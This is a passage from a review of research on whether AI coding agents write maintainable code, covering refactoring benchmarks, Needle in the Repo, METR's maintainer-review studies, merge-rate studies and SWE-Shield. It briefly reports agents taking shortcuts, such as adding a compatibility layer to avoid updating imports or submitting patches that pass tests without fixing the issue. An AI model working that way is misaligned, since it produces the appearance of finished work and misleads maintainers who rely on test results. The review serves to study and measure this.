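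Ben Amor and colleagues have newer, preliminary results on the combined tasks, graded by compilation and RefactoringMiner. GPT-5 mini solved 15 of 75 tasks in a single attempt. When it received the compiler's error messages and could try again, it solved 28 of 33. Both samples are small, but given the large improvement, most single-attempt failures probably came from broken code rather than misunderstood refactorings.

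### Leaving the design to the agent

Thillen and colleagues tested whether agents can choose a refactoring design as well as carry out someone else's. They collected 100 large refactorings from 87 repositories, which changed 92 files on average, and wrote two descriptions of each. One describes the refactoring in detail, while the other names only an area to improve, in about 38 characters.

Each task has behaviour tests and an average of 81 structural rules. Some rules check that the code contains a pattern the human programmers introduced, and others check that a pattern they removed is gone. An agent's score on a task is the share of rules its code satisfies, or zero if the tests find a major regression. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the highest average score when agents received the detailed description, at 69.6 per cent. When told only which area to improve, it scored 7.9 per cent, or 15.1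 per cent if it first wrote a plan.

The rules measure agreement with one human solution, and several good ones may exist, so the low scores don't prove that the refactoring was bad. But Thillen and colleagues also read a sample of the patches and found clear shortcuts. In one patch, the agent added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements.

Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* adds some evidence on whether scoring structure changes the ranking of agents. It contains 70 refactoring tasks, which an agent must complete without breaking any tests. An LLM judge then checks the result against criteria that human experts wrote for each task, such as whether the agent deleted the old copy of code it had moved. When the models used the same simple agent software, their test pass rates were between 65 and 75 per cent, but the share of tasks that met all the required criteria ranged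 from under 35 to 55 per cent, so tests alone would have understated the differences between them. By June 2026 the best overall score was 54.8 per cent, from Claude Fable 5.

### Needle in the Repo

Most requests to programmers are for features and fixes, with no reminder to keep the code well organised. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues released *Needle in the Repo* in March 2026 to test whether AI systems do so unprompted. The benchmark consists of 21 small C++ repositories, each with an ordinary request for a change. The researchers wrote each repository so that both a solution that fits the existing design and a tempting shortcut would produce working code, and neither is mentioned in the request.

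The final code must pass both functional tests and a structural check, all hidden from the model. Ten cases involve a single request. In the other eleven, requests arrive one at a time and the model builds on its own earlier code. Each case mainly tests one of nine dimensions of maintainability.

| Dimension | What a good solution does | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency control | Lets each module depend only on what it needs | 2 | 4.3% |
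| Responsibility decomposition | Keeps separate jobs in separate components | 2 | 15.2% |
| Interface discipline | Keeps interfaces narrow and implementations interchangeable | 2 | 26.1% |
| Reuse | Uses the repository's existing code instead of rewriting it | 3 | 31.9% |
| Extension structure | Adds behaviour without special cases in central code | 2 | 41.3% |
| Testability | Avoids hidden use of the clock or random numbers | 3 | 44.9% |
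| Change locality | Keeps a small change in one place | 3 | 47.8% |
| Side-effect isolation | Keeps logging and similar effects out of core logic | 2 | 47.8% |
| State ownership | Gives changeable data a clear owner | 2 | 58.7% |

Each dimension has only two or three cases, so one unusually hard case can determine the dimension's success rate. Only two of the 46 attempts at the two dependency cases succeeded.

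#### One case from start to finish

Case 001 is about change locality. A program uses a small function, `add`, in many places. The model is asked to make it work for whole numbers, then also for two types of decimal number, and finally for very large whole numbers too. The model must not edit the code that calls the function.

Most systems wrote a separate function for each type:

```cpp
int add(int x, int y) { return x + y; }
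float add(float x, float y) { return x + y; }
// ...and two more like these
```

C++ also allows a single definition, called a template, in which `T` stands for whatever type the caller supplies:

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T x, T y) { return x + y; }
```

Both versions return the right sums, so they pass every functional test. The structural check looks for a general definition, such as the template, and fails the code if it contains more than one function written for a specific type. Seventeen of the 23 systems failed for this reason. Zhu and colleagues argue that separate functions make the code harder to extend because each new type will need another definition.

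#### Results

The team tested 23 configurations, each a model with a particular way of running it, once on every case. This gave 483 outcomes.

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and the structural check | 175 | 36.2% |
| Failed only the tests | 152 | 31.5% |
| Failed only the structural check | 64 | 13.3% |
| Failed both | 50 | 10.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 8.7% |

Of the 239 solutions that passed every functional test, 64, or more than a quarter, failed the structural check. Grading by tests alone would therefore have raised the success rate from 36.2 to 49.5 per cent.

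Three cases account for 48 of those 64 outcomes. Case 001 accounts for 17, a case about reusing existing code for 16, and a case about dividing responsibilities between two modules for 15. In the other 18 cases combined, only 16 of 414 outcomes failed on structure alone. The 13.3 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on whether the checks in those three cases are fair.

The 4.3 per cent success rate on dependency control shows that these changes are hard for models, but tests would have caught most of the 44 failures. Zhu and colleagues attribute 54 of the 64 structure-only failures to cases on other dimensions, so at most ten of the dependency control failures can have passed the functional tests. The remaining failures, at least 34, either did not compile or failed those tests. In responsibility decomposition, however, at least 15 of the 39 failures passed every functional test.

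Success fell from 53.5 per cent on single requests to 20.6 per cent on series of requests. The best configurations, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 working as agents, each solved 12 of the 21 cases. On average, the 11 agent configurations solved 45.0 per cent, compared with 28.2 per cent for the 12 that called a model directly. The two groups contain different mixes of models, but eight of the nine models tested both ways did better as agents.

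These agents could read the repository but could not compile the code or run anything. Normal coding agents can do both, and would probably have fixed many of the compilation errors and some of the test failures. That would raise the overall success rate, but it might also raise the number of solutions that fail only on structure, because fifty outcomes failed both graders and an agent that fixed only their behaviour would leave the structural fault.

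### Whose idea of good structure?

Critics could object that a structural check enforces its author's taste, and Case 001 partly supports this objection. Four one-line functions are ordinary C++ and accept only the types that the program needs, whereas the template would also join two pieces of text. When requests for new types came later in the test, the systems that had written separate functions added a line for each type. Four copies of a thirty-line function would be a real burden, but each of these functions performs a single addition, so the burden is slight and a reasonable reviewer might accept either version.

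Other checks are open to the objection because they search for text instead of analysing the code. The program in case 021 already has code that reads and validates search filters, and the task is to accept filters in a new form, such as `status=open, priority=3`. A good solution passes the new form to the existing code. To detect a duplicate parser, the check searches for signs such as the standard C++ functions `std::stoi` and `std::isdigit`, which handle numbers. An agent could avoid that part of the check by writing a duplicate parser with other functions, and one that used `std::isdigit` for a legitimate purpose would fail. None of the 23 configurations passed this case.

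Zhu and colleagues reply that such text patterns are meaningful only in a repository written around them, where one route clearly fits the existing design, and are not general judgements about good code. In case 006, for example, the check looks for a new type with a name such as `SortView`. They argue that this name shows the agent followed an established pattern, because the repository already contains a family of similar types. They took the nine dimensions from long-standing design principles and present the benchmark as a way to diagnose particular weaknesses, not as a universal measure of maintainability.

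The team also validated each check while building its case, running it on solutions of the intended kind, typical shortcuts and near misses, and revising it until it separated them reliably. This is good evidence that the checks detect what the team intended. It is weaker evidence that other programmers would accept and reject the same solutions, and the paper reports no outside reviewers or attempts by human programmers.

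Human attempts would be most informative on the five cases that no configuration solved. In the second of the 21 cases, 16 systems passed every functional test, but all 16 failed the structural check. All the models may share a weakness, or the check may reject sound designs. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because OpenAI found faulty tests in most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited after its model kept failing them. Zhu and colleagues have published the checks, so outsiders can now investigate, but future models may also train on them.

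The objection mostly does not apply to SWE-Refactor because its instructions name the refactoring. A model that does something else has not done what the user asked, even if its design is good. RefactorBench's instructions are similarly explicit, although a check can still require details that the instructions leave open, as in the `gunzip` task. Because their instructions are explicit, neither benchmark tests whether an agent would choose a good structure on its own, which is the ability that matters when a user asks only for a feature.

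Benchmarks that leave the choice open have tried to remove arbitrary rules. Thillen and colleagues had a language model discard rules that enforced incidental choices such as exact names, and a human expert agreed with 80 per cent of its decisions in a small sample. Scale AI had independent experts look for criteria that were too close to the reference solution. But one of its published examples still requires a function called `delete_custom_domain` in a specific file, although the prompt mentions only "a dedicated utility function". The agent might be able to find the name in the tests, which Scale AI updates beforehand.

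Checks that look for a fault allow more designs than checks that look for a particular solution. A rule that fails any patch with three copies of the delivery threshold would accept a shared function, a configuration file or any other design that defines the threshold once. When agents chose their own refactoring in CodeTaste, they generally satisfied more of the rules about removing old patterns than those about introducing new ones, as one would expect if there are many acceptable ways to replace bad code. But checks that look for faults can catch only the ones their author anticipated.

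## METR's study: would maintainers merge patches that pass?

A maintainer reviewing a patch can object to anything in it, including faults that nobody thought to test for. METR has twice compared maintainer review with test results.

### The first study, August 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks took human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the projects' tests, and 38 per cent of its attempts passed all the tests.

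METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial further work. They rejected all 15, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
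| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

In the rows below the first, the patches that passed had nearly as many faults as those that failed. If that held generally, a high pass rate would be a poor guide to the rest of an agent's work. But the last column covers only four patches, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points.

One stdlib task asked for a function that cuts a section out of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them, so that an emoji built from several codes counts as one. The agent's version passed all 26 tests. But stdlib already had a function for counting them, and the agent wrote its own code instead and added unnecessary type checks. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation.

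METR estimated that this patch needed 15 minutes of repairs, and that the four passing patches needed 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than much other software.

### The second study, March 2026

For its next study, METR recruited people who decide what these projects merge. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush had four active maintainers review 296 patches by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Two maintain scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest.

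The patches addressed 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from September 2025.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state when the issue was open. For each patch, they accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR did not tell them which patches came from agents. Maintainers often saw several models' patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient as they reviewed more patches.

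METR made the review easier for the agents by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four passing patches of the first study. The tasks were also much smaller, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the first study.

The main comparison assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests, which is unfair to the agents when a test fails a sound patch. To check how often this happens, METR showed the maintainers 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found acceptable work on only one issue. But METR had not picked those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit had found many unfair tests in the benchmark, so sound patches may fail somewhat more often than they did in this sample.

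### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human reference patches and accepted only 68 per cent, although their projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68 per cent. If maintainers accepted a model's work on 34 per cent of tasks, its corrected score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50 per cent. The test scores need no correction, because all the reference patches pass the tests.

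On average, the models' merge rates were 34.9 points below their test scores before this correction and 24.2 points below after it. Dividing by 0.68 therefore raised the average merge rate by 10.7 points, so the rate before correction was about 23 per cent.

| Average over the five models | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | about 58% |
| Accepted by maintainers | about 23% |
| Accepted by maintainers, corrected | about 33% |

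The maintainers rejected about six in ten of the patches that passed the tests. After the correction, the figure is about four in ten, and METR summarizes it as roughly half.

Dividing by 68 per cent assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they do accept some bad ones, the agents' corrected scores are too high. The scores could also be too low, because a maintainer may have accepted a reference patch after recognising it as code already in the project.

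The baseline also rests on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 per cent. That range would put the corrected gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty, though even a 15-point gap would be substantial.

### How much maintainers disagree

Most of the rejected reference patches were probably close calls. On average, the maintainers rated the 47 patches as 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85 per cent of the patches at 80 per cent or higher. Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, argues in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that good and bad style are a matter of the maintainer's opinion.

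The results hardly changed when METR counted near misses as successes, including any test-passing patch that a maintainer rated more than 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. The models' corrected scores were still only about half their test scores. Most of the rejected agent patches must therefore have needed more than finishing touches.

The study cannot show how often two maintainers would disagree about the same patch, because each patch went to only one. Even for scikit-learn, which had two reviewers, METR split the patches between them. The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since one person reviewed all the pytest patches, the pytest gap could be due to a strict reviewer as easily as to bad patches.

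### Bugs and bad code

Maintainers could reject a patch for not fixing the issue, breaking other code, or being poorly written. The first two are functional errors, and a better test suite would have caught many of them. According to The Decoder, METR describes such errors as "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. Ritter points out that maintainers seldom complained of damage to other code, and suspects that the projects had too few tests where maintainers did reject patches.

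Only the code-quality rejections bear directly on maintainability, so the 24-point gap overstates the maintainability problems that tests miss. Even this category is a loose measure, since it includes departures from a project's style that may make little difference to later work. But maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection, so a patch that was both wrong and badly written may not be counted under code quality.

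The reasons patches failed changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches had not fixed the issue. Claude 4 Opus had almost the same merge rate as 3.7, though many of its failures were working patches with poor code instead of patches that failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

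METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a human would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

| Model | Reviewed patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, by tests | Time horizon, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
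| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 passed the tests about twice as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet the two models have the same time horizon when measured by maintainers' decisions. This is some evidence that models can rank differently under tests than under maintainer review, but it is rough because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short and METR had to extrapolate to get the time horizons.

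### Is the gap growing?

The corrected merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. Without GPT-5, the gap between the two measures is still 20.6 points, but there is little reason to believe it is widening.

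The LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better* draws the bolder conclusion from METR's data that language models had not become better programmers for over a year. It fits three simple models to the merge rates and compares their prediction errors. A flat line had the lowest error, at 0.0100, followed by a single step upwards at 0.0117 and METR's gentle slope at 0.0129.

That is far too much to conclude from five models. With so few points, a flat line can easily predict best even when there is real improvement, because it has the fewest parameters to estimate. One person who replied to the post objects that METR mixed companies' flagship models with cheaper ones, and that the data end just before a noticeable jump in quality. The merge rate can also miss progress. It barely moved when Claude 4 Opus produced working but untidy code on tasks where its predecessor had failed the tests.

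### What METR concludes

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, which may have made them more cautious. The correction partly allows for this because they reviewed the human patches under the same conditions.

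The sample is also narrow. It covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects and one set of agent software, and the newest model is more than a year old. The best agents now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, but METR's figures don't directly show how many of these agents' patches a maintainer would merge. Becker expects gaps like this to close quickly. According to The Decoder, he thinks even a tenfold shortfall would not last long if capabilities double every three to six months.

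METR recommends that people forecasting what AI will do in practice treat benchmark scores as one piece of evidence among others. A score of 60 per cent on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that an agent can resolve 60 per cent of real issues without help. METR suspects that the same problem affects benchmarks outside programming, but it still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models.

### Merge rates in real projects

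Agents now submit many pull requests to real projects, where maintainers' decisions determine what gets merged. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, October 2026) compared 1,130 agent pull requests with 1,130 human ones, all meant to improve a program's performance. Projects had merged 54.4 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 73.3 per cent of the humans'. The agents' patches were longer, with a median of 130.5 changed lines against 81, but the two groups did not differ in how much they changed the code's average cyclomatic complexity.

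This comparison is not controlled, although its result looks like METR's. Peng and colleagues matched the two groups only by the week of submission. The agents and humans worked on different problems, often in different repositories and programming languages, and projects differ in how they handle contributions. In METR's study, maintainers judged agent and human patches drawn from the same set of issues.

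Merge rates also depend on which pull requests researchers count. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 24,014 of 33,596 agent pull requests, or 71 per cent. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) apparently counts the same merges but leaves out pull requests that are still open, which raises the rate to 77 per cent. It reports 83 per cent for humans.

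That six-point gap probably understates the real difference. The human pull requests in this dataset come from repositories with at least 500 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), while those by agents come from repositories with at least 100. When *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) applied the 500-star minimum to the agents' pull requests too, their merge rate was 61 per cent.

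Merge rates also vary by type of work and by agent. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, projects merged 84 per cent of agents' documentation changes but only 55 per cent of their performance changes. Bug fixes are the closest match to SWE-bench tasks. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports a merge rate of 65 per cent for agents' bug fixes, ranging from 82 per cent for OpenAI Codex to 42 per cent for GitHub Copilot.

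A comparison of merge rates can reverse once researchers account for the repository. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests that change the configuration of servers and cloud services. Some came from developers who had used an agent without declaring it in the pull request, which the researchers detected from traces in the commits. Projects merged 87.4 per cent of these, compared with 78.9 per cent of human pull requests. But within the same repository, after adjustment for size, tool and date, the merge rate for undeclared agent work was 4 percentage points lower than for human work.

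This can happen because agents are more common in repositories that merge most of what they receive. Suppose one project merges 90 per cent of human patches and 86 per cent of agent patches, and a stricter one merges 60 and 56 per cent. The agent rate is 4 points lower in both. If agents send nine-tenths of their patches to the first project and humans split theirs equally between the two, the overall rates are 83 per cent for agents and 75 per cent for humans.

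Who submits the patch also seems to matter. Barrak and colleagues found that projects merged 86.6 per cent of pull requests containing Copilot's work when a developer submitted them, but 70.3 per cent when Copilot opened them itself. The developers may have chosen better patches or corrected them, or maintainers may trust a person more. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a more closely matched comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human ones from the same authors and projects, although the tasks still differed.

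Real merge decisions usually don't reveal what a maintainer thought of the code either. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 performance fixes by agents and found that maintainers gave no reason for 61 per cent of the rejections. A project's past experience with agents predicted acceptance better than nearly anything the researchers recorded about the fix. Maintainers merged 33 per cent of the fixes in repositories that had accepted few of their earlier agent pull requests, and 84 per cent in those that had accepted the largest share.

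Qi and colleagues also ran 30 of the merged fixes. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower, and 14 changed its behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Maintainers evidently accept faulty patches, although METR's correction assumes they never do.

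## SWE-Shield: rules found in past code reviews

When maintainers do explain a decision, they often state a rule that would apply to other patches. For example, a reviewer might object that a certain kind of function should pass errors to its caller instead of handling them itself. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, collected such rules from past reviews and built a benchmark, SWE-Shield, that checks whether agents follow them.

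### What a design constraint is

Yu and colleagues call these rules design constraints. A constraint narrows the choice between solutions that may all work. It describes a problem and one or more design options, each with example code and the conditions under which it applies. In the online shop, the problem might be that several parts of the program need to know whether an order ships free. The option would be to call `ships_free`, if the program has already subtracted any discount. The benchmark leaves out plain bug reports and simple style rules.

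Projects seldom write these rules down, because the rules tend to come up only when someone breaks one. The reviewer leaves a comment, the author changes the patch, and the reasoning stays in the discussion, often mixed with other concerns or spread over several pull requests. Tests rarely cover the rules either, since programmers mostly write tests for the behaviour requested in an issue.

Estimates of how often developers discuss design vary widely. *Cross-Dataset Design Discussion Mining* (2020) reports that an average of 14 per cent of discussions in earlier studies were about design. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) found at least one design trade-off in 60 per cent of review threads about Linux's memory management. Their figure is higher partly because they counted a thread if any of its decisions involved a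 trade-off, and the threads averaged about three decisions each. Many projects also keep instruction files for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 98 per cent of projects' instruction sets contain at least one rule, most often about code conventions, building the software or how the agent should work.

### The fix that Django reverted

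The main example in the paper comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Wesseling reported in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield* that a form could list the same option twice if the developer had limited the options with a condition that joined database tables. The fix in Wesseling's *limit_ForeignKey.2.patch* added a call to `distinct()`, which makes the database drop duplicate rows.

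Django's developers accepted this fix but later reverted it because it caused errors with some custom fields. The database system PostgreSQL cannot compare values of its built-in type for geometric points, so it cannot identify duplicates among them. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years. Reviewers of a new pull request then compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`, which checks whether each option has a match and so lists it only once.

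Yu and colleagues gave the same issue to an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The agent also used `distinct()`, and SWE-bench counts the issue as solved.

This is good evidence that the tests are weak, but less good evidence that tests cannot measure design. The errors on PostgreSQL are wrong behaviour, and a test with the right database and field type would catch them. A Django developer asked for that test, and Wesseling replied that it was hard to write. Achtemichuk (2021), in *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield*, reported that the accepted solution's query took 26 seconds on a MySQL database with 3.4 million users. Django's developers could not reproduce the problem on a newer version of MySQL and closed the report, and Achtemichuk went back to the old code. Choices like this depend on circumstances, so SWE-Shield attaches conditions to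 each option.

### From review comments to constraints

The issues come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For each one, Yu and colleagues gathered the pull request that resolved it and the 20 most similar pull requests in the same project. A language model processed the review comments six at a time and extracted each design suggestion with its reasons. It then compared the code before and after the comment to see whether the code's author had adopted the suggestion. The team also kept rejected suggestions because they could supply alternatives or conditions.

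The next step grouped suggestions that addressed similar problems, giving some extra weight to those from the same discussion. A language model then turned each group into one or more constraints, producing 10,885 in total. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 374 and judged 90.4 per cent of them valid.

SWE-Shield linked issues to constraints from the reviews of their own pull requests, and to constraints from elsewhere in the project's history that resembled the changes in the reference patch. Two annotators read all 2,458 proposed links, a third settled their disagreements, and 1,787 links remained. The paper calls these constraints, but each is a pair of an issue and a constraint. They cover 495 issues, an average of 3.6 per issue, in six projects. Django and SymPy come from Verified, and Ansible, Teleport, Flipt and Open Library come from Pro.

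A language model that turns comments into general rules may add things the reviewer never wrote. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka et al., 2026) examined 12 rules that a similar system had extracted at a Japanese company. Of the 56 clauses in those rules, only two were explicit in the original discussion. Another 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had written, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. SWE-Shield's annotators required explicit evidence for each constraint, which should have removed the worst of these additions.

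### How SWE-Shield scores a patch

Three language models check each patch against each of the issue's constraints and label the constraint satisfied, violated or neutral. Neutral means the constraint does not apply to the patch, perhaps because the agent solved the problem without the function that the constraint concerns. The final label is satisfied or violated only if at least two models chose that label, and neutral otherwise.

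Each patch then falls into one of three groups, which give the benchmark its three rates:

- The design satisfaction rate is the share of patches to which at least one constraint applies and which satisfy every constraint that applies.
- The design violation rate is the share that violate at least one.
- The design neutral rate is the share to which none applies.

A patch that breaks one rule counts as a violation no matter how many others it follows, just as one failure keeps an assignment in SWE-CoWork from counting as completed. If four rules apply to every patch, an agent that follows each one 87 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will have a violation rate of 43 per cent.

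### Results

Yu and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and agent software, all with models from 2025.

| Model and agent software | Part | Passed tests | Satisfied | Violated | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Live-SWE-agent | Verified | 77% | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonar | Verified | 74% | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Kimi K2, Lingxi | Verified | 70% | 33% | 43% | 24% |
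| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent | Pro | 43% | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| GPT-5, SWE-agent | Pro | 30% | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Kimi K2, SWE-agent | Pro | 18% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-agent | Pro | 13% | 42% | 40% | 19% |

The highest violation rate is 45.85 per cent in the paper's text but 43.39 per cent in its detailed results. Depending on the agent, between 35 and 53 per cent of the patches that passed the tests also satisfied their constraints. The rest include neutral patches, so they can't all be counted as violations.

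The four models tested on the Pro part used the same agent software, which makes them the fairest comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures. Among the other three, the highest pass rate was more than double the lowest, but satisfaction was about 40 per cent for each. The four models together violated 377 different constraints, but only 35 of these were violated by all four.

### Does passing the tests predict compliance?

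Yu and colleagues also asked whether, for a given agent, the patches that pass are more likely to comply than the patches that fail. The strongest association they found was for Kimi K2 on the Verified part. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 62 | 108 | 36% |
| Failed the tests | 17 | 55 | 24% |

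If passing and compliance were unrelated, about 55 or 56 of the passing patches would satisfy their constraints, so 62 is only slightly more than expected. The chi-squared statistic, χ², adds up such differences over the whole table. Cramér's V converts it to a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (one result determines the other). For a table of this size,

V = √(χ² / *n*),

where *n* is the number of patches. Here V is 0.1157, which the paper gives in its summary as 0.11. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. For the other six combinations, V was between 0 and 0.07.

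The paper states that it leaves neutral patches out of the calculation, but its published value of V for Kimi K2 can be reproduced only by counting them as "not satisfied", as in the table above. A patch to which no rule applies has not broken one, so grouping neutral patches with those that broke a rule could hide a real association or create a false one. The paper does not report how many neutral patches passed the tests, so readers cannot correct the calculation.

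In six of the seven combinations, patches that passed the tests satisfied their constraints more often than those that failed, by between 1 and 13 percentage points. With about 250 patches per agent, a weak association would often not be statistically significant, and mistakes by the judges would tend to make it look even weaker. The data therefore support the claim that passing the tests is a poor guide to whether a particular patch satisfies its constraints, but they do not establish that the two are unrelated.

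### Giving agents the rules

The agents may have violated the constraints because they had not seen them. Yu and colleagues tested this by giving agents the constraints for each issue and asking them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37 to 31 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 40 to 35. Every model's rate stayed above 30 per cent, and all except GPT-5 passed fewer tests than before.

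Agents may find it hard to apply a rule even when they are given it. But some of the remaining violations could be errors by the judges, or could involve constraints that did not fit the issue. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these explanations because it grades compliance with tests instead of LLM judges. It has 303 repair tasks built around rules from review comments, each with one set of tests for the bug and another for the rule. In one task, a program has to raise an error when it meets a type of data it cannot store, and the rule requires the error message to name the type. Every task has a reference patch that passes both sets of tests, so it is always possible to comply.

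The agents received the rule along with the bug report, but 221 of the 644 patches that fixed the bug (34 per cent) broke the rule. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed the rule in 70.5 per cent of its working patches, compared with 54.6 per cent when it had not seen the rule. These figures don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because SWE-Shield includes only tasks where a natural fix would break the rule. They do confirm that agents often break rules they have been given, and that some review rules can be turned into tests. The method works only for rules with a testable effect, so SWE-Shield excludes requests about matters such as naming and formatting.

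How often agents follow a rule also depends on what kind of rule it is. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, tested three models on 121 tasks. Without extra guidance, the models followed 88 to 96 per cent of the norms about behaviour, such as compatibility with existing code, but only 25 to 34 per cent of those about tests, documentation, changelogs, style and type annotations. One patch passed all 171 functional checks but lacked the changelog entry that the project's contribution guide requires. With guidance extracted from the repository, the models followed 33 to 49 per cent of the norms in the second group. Much of what they missed was work that accompanies a code change, and these omissions are easier to fix than a bad design.

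### The judges and the reference patches

Two experienced developers checked SWE-Shield's verdicts on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8 per cent of them. The paper also reports a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.79. This is inconsistent with 80.8 per cent agreement, which would give a kappa of at most 0.71 if people and judges used the three labels in the same proportions. At least two of the three judges agreed 95 per cent of the time, but judges who picked labels at random would do so 78 per cent of the time. One mistaken "violated" fails a patch, so errors in about a fifth of the verdicts could change the rates considerably.

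The lack of a human baseline is a bigger problem. Yu and colleagues note that some of the human reference patches break relevant constraints, but do not report how many. METR's maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the reference patches they reviewed. Without a similar figure for SWE-Shield, nobody can tell how far a satisfaction rate of 50 per cent falls short of what human programmers achieve.

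The reference patches also had an advantage because they are the versions that came out of review, while the agents' first attempts had no reviewer. A language model recorded a suggestion as adopted only after checking that the earlier code went against it and the later code followed it. So when a constraint comes from the issue's own pull request, the human author had often broken the rule too, before a reviewer pointed it out. Comparing the agents' attempts with the humans' first drafts would be fairer, and SWE-Shield's data might allow this.

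### Do old rules still hold?

A rule from an old review may no longer describe how the project works. SWE-Shield's annotators checked that each rule was relevant to the issue, but their listed criteria did not include whether the project still followed it. The paper also gives no date limit for the reviews, so some rules may come from discussions after the issue was resolved. An agent could not have learned those rules from the code it received.

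The later Linux study, by largely the same group, handles both problems more carefully. Zhou and colleagues found a relevant precedent for 34 per cent of review threads, so old decisions are often useful. But they treat each precedent as a hypothesis and have the agent check it against the current code. In one example, the better way to clear large blocks of memory depends on how the system is configured. Their knowledge base stops at the end of 2024, and all the patches in their benchmark are from 2025 or later.

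Outdated rules can also do harm when agents receive them as instructions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects whose instruction files specified one convention while the code used another. Two popular agents followed the outdated file in 90 per cent of their choices. In a similar experiment, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports that agents chose the better of two conventions every time when given a correct rule, 33 per cent of the time when given only the existing code, and never when given an outdated rule.

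## FrontierCode: grading by maintainers' criteria

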